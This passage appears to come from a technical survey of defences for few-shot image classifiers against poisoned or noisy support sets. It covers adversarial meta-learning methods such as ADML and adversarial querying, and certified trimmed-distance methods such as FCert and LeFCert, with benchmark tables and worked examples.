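Accuracy is higher with DDSF in every row, but most of the improvement has little to do with noise. When supports go from clean to noisy, one-shot accuracy falls by 11.2 points for the baseline and 11.3 for DDSF. Five-shot accuracy falls by 9.2 and 8.2 points. These figures don't show how many of the noisy supports DDSF finds. The method is quick, adding about half a second of training per task.

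*Reliable Few-shot Learning under Dual Noises* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents DETA++, which compares small regions of the support images with one another and gives less weight to regions and images that seem irrelevant to the task. On support sets containing images from unknown classes, it improved six existing methods by 2.7 to 6.6 points. DETA++ doesn't flag suspicious support sets. Its image weights could serve as a detection score, but a group of altered images that resemble each other might receive high weights.

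Detectors for large training sets can compare each example with thousands of others. *From Theory to Practice* (2025) applies one of these, spectral signatures, to 50,285 social media posts about health that serve as examples for a language model. The method finds the direction in which the posts' representations vary most and flags the posts furthest along it. It removed 873 posts (1.7%), but this is little evidence of its accuracy because the cut-off was set in advance to flag about the top 2%. A few-shot class with five altered images has no clean majority for them to stand out from.

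### Few-shot learners that detect attacks on other classifiers

Some methods that combine few-shot learning with adversarial detection solve a different problem. They use a few-shot learner to detect attacks, usually on an ordinary classifier. MetaAdvDet, for example, is designed for cases where defenders have only a few examples of a new attack. Ma and colleagues give it 2-way tasks in which one class contains real images and the other contains images altered by one type of attack. As in MAML, a copy of the network trains on a small support set with both kinds of image, then labels new images as real or altered.

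Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Generalization in Few-Shot Learning for Detecting Unknown Adversarial Examples*, detect adversarial images with a prototypical network that has one prototype for normal images and one for adversarial images. They chose it partly because MAML's nested training takes too long with deep backbones. *Sibai* uses a few-shot learner to find poisoned contributions in federated learning, where many users train one model together.

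MetaAdvDet could check each support image before the classifier uses it. It might recognise the images in Oldewage and colleagues' swap attack, which come from ordinary query attacks. It is less likely to recognise images that an attacker has optimised jointly to disrupt learning, unless its own support set contains examples of them. Detectors of this kind also assume that someone has correctly labelled their few examples as normal or adversarial, so an attacker who can corrupt those examples could poison the detector itself.

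## Making predictions withstand a corrupted support set

Rejecting a suspicious support set may leave a user with no examples. The alternative is a classifier that still labels queries correctly after learning from a partly corrupted support set. Researchers have tried to build one by meta-training on adversarial images and by changing how the classifier compares queries with support examples. So far, only the second approach has produced proven guarantees.

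### Training MAML on perturbed supports and queries

Yin, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Meta-Learning*, perturbed images in both of MAML's loops. Their method, ADML, adapts two copies of the network in each episode. One copy adapts to perturbed supports and then classifies clean queries, while the other adapts to clean supports and then classifies perturbed queries. The outer loop changes the starting values to lower both losses, so that the network can adapt well even when only the supports or only the queries are perturbed.

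They compared ADML with MAML-AD, a simpler method that mixes clean and perturbed images in both loops. The table shows accuracy on clean queries in 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks when the attacker perturbs none, two or all five of each class's support images. The 95% confidence intervals are about ±0.7 to ±1 percentage points.

| Supports perturbed per class | 0 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 61.5% | 56.7% | 41.5% |
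| Relation network | 63.9% | 56.5% | 42.7% |
| MAML-AD | 57.1% | 54.1% | 43.2% |
| ADML | 59.4% | 58.1% | 58.1% |

ADML gives up two points of clean accuracy and then loses about one more point when every support is perturbed, while MAML loses 20 and the relation network 21. On 1-shot tasks, ADML loses 7.9 points and MAML loses 19.5. ADML is also more accurate on perturbed queries with clean supports, at 57.0% compared with MAML's 36.7%.

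These numbers come from a weak attack. Yin and colleagues made every perturbation with the one-step fast gradient sign method and computed the gradient on a separate, fixed network (VGG16) instead of the classifier under attack. They used the same network to make the training perturbations, so ADML was tested on the kind of perturbation it had been trained on. MAML's results suggest that the perturbations shift all images in a similar way. After adapting to perturbed supports, it classified perturbed queries more accurately than clean ones (45.5% against 41.5%), presumably because the supports and perturbed queries had shifted in a similar way.

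### Perturbing only the queries

Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, proposed adversarial querying, which leaves the supports clean. In each episode, the classifier adapts to the support set as usual. Projected gradient descent then perturbs the queries to raise the adapted classifier's loss, and the outer loop updates θ to lower it. In the notation of the first section, the training problem is

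minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x + δ, g(S)), y), with no pixel change in δ larger than ε

The method works with any few-shot classifier that has an outer loop or its equivalent. With an attack of n steps, training takes n + 1 times as many gradient computations.

Adversarial querying makes prototypical networks more robust but greatly reduces their clean accuracy. On 5-way 5-shot miniImageNet tasks, a 20-step attack on the queries with ε = 8/255 reduced an ordinary prototypical network's accuracy from 70.2% to 0.0%. With adversarial querying, the network scored 52.0% on clean queries and 28.0% under attack. On CIFAR-FS, adversarial querying lowered clean accuracy from 79.7% to 63.5% and raised accuracy under attack from 0.0% to 40.1%.

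These results concern query attacks. To protect against support poisoning, training would have to solve a different problem:

minimise over θ the average of max L(f(x, g(S + δ)), y)

Goldblum and colleagues considered perturbing only the supports but rejected it because their goal was accuracy on attacked queries. That reason doesn't apply when the concern is corrupted supports. Computation is a bigger obstacle, since every attack step on MAML would need a gradient through the whole inner loop. Prototypical networks have no inner loop, so trying it on them would take the least computation.

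One of their experiments still involves perturbed supports. As a possible defence, they trained MAML on adversarial images while it adapted at test time. At each inner step, they perturbed the support images to raise the current loss and trained the network on the perturbed images. They then measured how well it labelled clean queries. The table gives 5-way 5-shot accuracy on miniImageNet.

| | Clean supports, clean queries | Clean supports, attacked queries | Perturbed supports, clean queries |
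|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 60.3% | 0.0% | 32.5% |
| MAML with adversarial querying | 33.5% | 23.1% | 33.0% |
| The same, with perturbed supports in training too | 30.0% | 22.6% | 30.4% |
| ADML, reimplemented | 47.8% | 18.5% | 47.3% |

After adversarial querying, perturbing the supports barely lowers MAML's accuracy, but only because MAML has already lost 27 points on clean data. It ends up at 33.0%, about the same as ordinary MAML after the perturbation. Xu and colleagues needed more than two well-chosen support images to lower MAML's accuracy that much, so for a user who fears one or two bad supports, adversarial querying loses more accuracy than it saves.

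ADML keeps 47.3%, which is consistent with its training on perturbed supports. But the attack on the queries brings it below chance, so much of its robustness in the original tests was due to the weak attack. The attack in the last column is also mild, because it raises the loss on the supports, whereas Oldewage and colleagues' joint attack raises the loss on the queries after adaptation.

### Which loop needs the adversarial images

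Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *On Fast Adversarial Robustness Adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, asked whether MAML needs adversarial images in the inner loop at all. They compared two versions on 5-way 1-shot miniImageNet tasks, with a training bound of 2/255. One version adds an adversarial loss to both loops. The other adds it only to the outer loop, where the objective for each episode becomes

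loss on clean queries + γ · loss on attacked queries

The two versions had nearly the same accuracy across 2,400 test tasks, with attacks of up to 10/255. Both were far more accurate than ordinary MAML under attack and slightly less accurate on clean queries. Training on adversarial images during adaptation at test time also changed little, lowering clean accuracy from 40.9% to 39.6% and raising accuracy under attack from 22.9% to 23.5%.

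Adversarial querying is the extreme case, with no clean loss. It scored about 2 points higher under attack than training with γ = 0.2, but 11 points lower on clean queries, so keeping the clean loss is better for most users. Wang and colleagues also added a task on unlabelled images, which they report improved on adversarial querying by 2 points under attack and 9 on clean queries.

The finding that the outer loop is enough comes from measuring robustness to attacks on queries. It may partly carry over to attacks on supports, because the same backbone turns both into features. If its features shift less when a query is perturbed, they should also shift less when a support is perturbed. The 1.3-point loss after adversarial adaptation is consistent with this. But a joint attack can combine many small shifts, and measuring how much protection remains would require testing with that attack.

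More recent work follows the same general approach. Lee and colleagues generate their adversarial images in a separate step before training and, as described earlier, their tests don't isolate the support set. None of these methods helps against wrong labels or a photograph of the wrong animal, because they train only on small changes to correctly labelled images.

### Trimming distances instead of averaging embeddings

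*FCert* (2024), by contrast, puts no limit on how an altered image may look. It keeps the backbone fixed and changes the classification rule. For each class, it measures the distance from the query to each of the K supports, discards the extremes and averages the rest, instead of using a single distance to the class average.

Let d₁ ≤ d₂ ≤ … ≤ d_K be the sorted distances from the query to the supports of class c. FCert drops the m smallest and the m largest, and the class's robust distance is

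R_c = (d_{m+1} + … + d_{K−m}) / (K − 2m)

The query gets the label with the smallest R_c. At least one distance has to remain, so m can be at most (K − 1)/2, rounded down. *FCert* uses this maximum by default, which makes R_c the median distance when K is odd.

Dropping large distances stops an attacker from pushing a class away with one far-off image. Dropping small ones is just as important, because an attacker can also alter a dog picture so that its embedding nearly matches a cat query's, which makes the dog class look close.

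Taking the median distance doesn't require thousands of examples, unlike computing a robust average of high-dimensional embeddings. Each distance is a single number, and five numbers are enough to take a median.

The rule isn't quite a prototypical network with outliers removed. For squared Euclidean distance and m = 0,

R_c = ‖z − c‖² + (average squared distance of the supports from their own prototype c)

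where z is the query's embedding. Even without trimming, a class whose supports are widely scattered is therefore at a disadvantage compared with its treatment in a prototypical network. This cost seems small with good encoders. *FCert* reports clean accuracy similar to that of a prototypical network with CLIP and with DINOv2, an image encoder that Meta trained without labels.

### Upper and lower bounds on the robust distance

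Changing one support image changes only one of the K distances. This makes it possible to calculate the worst case exactly. Suppose the attacker may replace T supports of class c, with T no larger than m. To raise R_c as far as possible, they turn the T smallest distances into large ones. Every remaining distance moves down T places in the sorted list, so the average now covers distances that used to be T places further up:

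R_c^max(T) = (d_{m+1+T} + … + d_{K−m+T}) / (K − 2m)

To lower R_c, they turn the T largest distances into small ones:

R_c^min(T) = (d_{m+1−T} + … + d_{K−m−T}) / (K − 2m)

All the distances on the right come from the clean support set. For example, if the distances are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and m = 1, then R_c is 3, and one altered image can move it no lower than 2 and no higher than 4.

If the classifier predicts class a, that label is certain to survive T arbitrary changes in every class when

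R_a^max(T) < R_c^min(T) for every other class c

If the attacker can make only T changes in total, they might split them between a and its closest rival. The condition then has to hold for every split, with t changes in a and T − t in the rival:

R_a^max(t) < R_c^min(T − t) for every other class c and every t from 0 to T

The largest T that meets the condition is the query's certified poisoning size. For five shots and m = 2, the label stays the same after one change per class if the fourth-nearest support of class a is closer to the query than the second-nearest support of any other class. It stays the same after two changes per class if every support of class a is closer to the query than every support of every other class.

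*FCert* also proves that the certified size is tight. An attacker who alters one more image can force a wrong label or at least a tie, unless their changes are restricted further. Replacing T supports with copies of the class's own image that is furthest from the query is enough to reach the upper bound, and no optimised perturbation within the budget can do more harm.

Users can calculate a certificate without the clean support set, which they don't have. If the received set differs from the clean one in at most T images per class, then replacing at most T images per class in the received set would give the clean one. A certificate calculated on the received set therefore proves that the clean set would have given the same label, but not that this label is correct.

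### The running example with trimmed distances

Each class in the running example has three supports, so FCert drops the smallest and the largest distance and keeps the middle one.

| | Clean | Corruption 1 | Corruption 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of A's third example | 2 | −10 | 22 |
| Distances from the query at 2.5 to A | 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 12.5 | 1.5, 2.5, 19.5 |
| Robust distance to A | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
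| Distances from the query to B | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 | 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 |
| Robust distance to B | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Label for the query | A | A | A |

The query keeps its label under both corruptions, although each one flipped it in the ordinary prototypical network. This follows from the clean column. One arbitrary change in every class can raise A's robust distance to at most 2.5 and bring B's no lower than 3.5. A therefore remains closer, so the label A is certified for one change per class.

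The guarantee no longer holds if two of A's supports are changed. If A's supports were at 0, −10 and −10, their distances to the query would be 2.5, 12.5 and 12.5. The median distance would be 12.5, so the query would go to B.

On clean data, the boundary is at 4. The classifier can certify A for every query below 3 and B for every query above 5, but it can't certify a prediction for queries in between against even one change.

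Corruption also makes certificates harder to obtain. Under corruption 1, the upper bound for A is 12.5, far above B's lower bound of 3.5. The label is still correct, but a user who has only the corrupted set can't certify it.

### What FCert achieves in tests

The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of queries that the classifier labels correctly and whose certified size is at least T. No attack within the budget can push accuracy below this figure. *FCert* compares it with the accuracy of prototypical networks and linear heads under one particular attack. A stronger attack might lower those baselines' accuracy further, but FCert's certified accuracy was already higher on CUB, CIFAR-FS and tieredImageNet.

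The paper charts most of these results, but one table shows FCert's accuracy under an actual attack on CUB tasks with 15 classes and 15 shots. In that test, FCert dropped the five smallest and five largest distances.

| Altered supports per class, out of 15 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.0% | 97.4% | 94.0% | 53.6% | 0% |

Accuracy hardly falls until the attacker alters more than the five images that FCert can drop, and then it collapses. With eight altered images, the attacker has the majority in every class. A smaller m does not make the decline smoother, and in the paper's tests a larger m improved certified accuracy without reducing clean accuracy.

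The method adds almost no computation. With CLIP on CUB, labelling a query took 0.36 milliseconds, compared with 0.34 for a prototypical network. It needs only embeddings, so it also works with encoders that a company offers as a service without releasing the weights.

FCert can cover the attacks in earlier sections that change few enough images of one class. With five shots, these include Xu and colleagues' single well-chosen image and Oldewage and colleagues' attack on a fifth of each class. FCert can't cover Tan and colleagues' attack or Liu and colleagues' main backdoor attack, because both change all five supports of a class. No rule that relies on the supports alone could cover them, since no clean support is left to learn the class from.

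### Adding class names

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adds class names, which altered support images can't change. Its method, LeFCert, is a version of FCert for encoders such as CLIP. For class c, let t_c be the embedding of a phrase such as "A photo of a dog". LeFCert calculates

R_c = (sum of the trimmed distances from the query to the supports) + λ · q_c · (distance from the query to t_c)

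where q_c is the trimmed mean of the distances between the class's supports and t_c. The label is again the class with the smallest R_c. Both trimmed terms have bounds like FCert's, and the distance from the query to the text doesn't depend on the supports, so the certificate works the same way. It is valid but not necessarily tight. The images whose replacement would raise one term the most may not be those that would raise the other.

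The method's theorem mistakenly sorts the distances from largest to smallest, which swaps the upper and lower bounds. An implementation needs to sort them from smallest to largest for the formulas to be correct.

The table compares LeFCert with three other certified methods on 5-way 10-shot tasks, all using CLIP. Each cell lists clean accuracy, followed by certified accuracy when one and when three of the 50 support images are altered.

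| | CIFAR-FS | tieredImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among nearest supports | 80 / 76 / 48% | 82 / 76 / 56% | 86 / 78 / 46% |
| Vote among separate classifiers (DPA) | 88 / 86 / 60% | 88 / 82 / 66% | 94 / 92 / 66% |
| FCert | 88 / 84 / 72% | 92 / 88 / 70% | 96 / 88 / 66% |
| LeFCert | 98 / 98 / 96% | 98 / 96 / 92% | 96 / 94 / 84% |

On CIFAR-FS, LeFCert's clean accuracy is 98%, against 88% for FCert. On tieredImageNet with three altered images, LeFCert certifies 92% of queries, against 70% for FCert. Each figure is based on only 50 queries, so the 10-point gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-FS is a difference of five queries. The gap was similar in a second test with 100 queries per class from a single task, where clean accuracy was 99% for LeFCert and 85% for FCert.

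Every method in the table certifies 0% when five images are altered. With ten shots, FCert and LeFCert can drop at most the four smallest and four largest distances, and the attacker might put all five altered images into one class.

It is unclear how much of LeFCert's lead comes from the support set. CLIP can classify a query by comparing it with the class names alone. This classifier doesn't use the support images, so its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy for any number of altered images, including five. That accuracy is probably high for five everyday classes, but the comparison doesn't include this baseline.

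The scale of the two terms is another reason to want it. LeFCert uses λ = 25 with cosine distance. If the supports were 0.7 away from their class name, for example, the distance to the text would have a weight of 17.5, and the mean of the two remaining image distances a weight of 2. The class name might then decide most labels. That helps when CLIP has learned the name, but a user who needs few-shot learning because a category is new or obscure can't count on that.

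### Smaller changes and a shared budget

Both certificates above assume the most powerful attacker, who can replace an image with anything and choose a different corruption for every query. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

LeFCert-L assumes that the attacker changes each altered image by a Euclidean distance of at most r. It uses the smoothed embeddings of Pautov and colleagues, which average over many noisy copies of an image and so can't move by more than L·r. Each distance therefore shifts only a little, and some queries keep their certificate even if the attacker alters most of a class. LeFCert-LD also denoises each copy with an image-generating model before embedding it. On tieredImageNet, LeFCert-LD certified 62% of queries with five altered images and 48% with seven, where the methods that assume no limit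 on the change certified none.

The limit is extremely small, however. The tests used r = 0.1 on 224 × 224-pixel images. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attack that shifts every colour value by 8/255 has a length of about 12, more than a hundred times the limit. A change of length 0.1 spread evenly over the image shifts each colour value by less than a tenth of one brightness step (1/255). LeFCert-LD also took about an hour for ten tasks on tieredImageNet, compared with five seconds for LeFCert.

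Training could make the embedding more stable without the noisy copies. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, penalise a network during training when random noise moves its embedding further than a chosen limit allows. Under a strong attack on handwritten digits, their prototype classifier kept 52.9% accuracy, while networks without the penalty failed almost completely. They tested ordinary classifiers on altered test inputs. The method checks the limit only at random points, so it does not prove that the limit holds everywhere.

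The other variant, LeFCert-C, uses the fact that all queries share one support set. An ordinary certificate treats each query separately and assumes the attacker can use the whole budget against it. But if four altered images are all in the dog class, none of them is in the cat class. LeFCert-C checks every way of dividing the budget among the classes and counts how many queries lose their guarantee in the worst case. With four altered images, this raised certified accuracy from 90% to 94% on CIFAR-FS and from 71% to 85% on tieredImageNet, without any change to the classifier. FCert reached 37% and 49% in the same test.

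### Conditions on the encoder and the number of shots

*FCert* assumes the encoder comes from a trusted party. If someone has poisoned the encoder, distances between embeddings may be wrong even with a clean support set, and the certificate only proves that the supports can't make them worse. It also doesn't cover an attacker who alters the query.

The calculation works with any fixed encoder, including the baselines' four-layer backbones, but the number of queries it can certify depends on how well the encoder separates the classes. CLIP usually places all the supports of the right class close to the query, but a prototypical network that reaches 68% on clean 5-shot tasks often won't. Results with CLIP therefore don't predict how many queries could be certified with a small network.

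FCert needs at least three shots per class to tolerate one altered image, five to tolerate two and nine to tolerate four. With one or two shots, it can't drop anything. Wrong labels count towards the limit like any other change. At an error rate of 20%, 5.8% of five-shot classes would have three or more wrong labels, which exceeds the limit of two.

### Extending the guarantees to relation networks and MAML

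FCert's bounds depend on each support contributing a separate number. A relation network sums the feature maps of a class before comparing them with the query, so one altered image can change the score in any way the relation module allows. MAML fits this requirement even less well, because every support changes the weights used to label every query.

A relation network could meet the condition with a small change. It could score the query against each support separately, drop the m highest and m lowest of the K scores, and average the rest, instead of pooling the maps. One altered image would then change only one score, and the same argument would give bounds, with high scores in place of short distances. This holds whatever score the module gives an unfamiliar image, provided that batch normalisation uses fixed statistics.

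In the running example, the module from the relation network section gives anything below −1 a score of 0.9, so under corruption 1 it assigned B's examples at 6 and 8 to A. Scoring a query at 6 against each of A's supports (0, 1 and −10) separately gives 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9. A's median score is 0.04 and B's is 0.5, so the query is correctly assigned to B. This method needs K times as many passes through the relation module and relies on 1-shot comparisons, which are less accurate. Neither *FCert* nor its successor tests it, so its accuracy on clean support sets is unknown.

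For MAML, the DPA method in the table above offers an indirect way. DPA (deep partition aggregation) divides the support set into separate groups, builds one classifier from each and takes a vote. A 5-way 5-shot support set makes five groups with one image per class, and MAML would adapt to each group on its own. An altered image affects only the group it belongs to. It can take at most one vote from the winning label and give it to another, so the winner's lead shrinks by at most two. The label is certain to survive T altered images if

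votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up > 2T

With five votes, a unanimous label stays the same if two images are altered, and a label with a 4–1 majority stays the same if one is altered. This argument applies to any few-shot classifier, but *FCert* tested DPA only with prototypical networks. It reports that its own rule consistently did better than DPA under attack.

A vote among MAML classifiers would probably certify few queries, because MAML's 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet is 48.7%. If the five votes were independent, 17% of queries would have at least four correct votes, the minimum for a correct label that survives one altered image. Real votes tend to agree on easy queries, which would raise the figure. The limit of one altered image also applies to the whole support set rather than to each class. An attacker who alters one image in each class could put an altered image in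 all five groups, and the vote couldn't certify a prediction in that case, though FCert can.

The remaining option is to run FCert on the features of MAML's starting network and skip the inner loop. Raghu and colleagues reached 62.2% on 5-shot tasks using features without adaptation, against 63.1% for full MAML, so the loss of clean accuracy may be small. The certificate would apply to FCert's rule on those features, but not to a classifier that adapts its weights to the support set.
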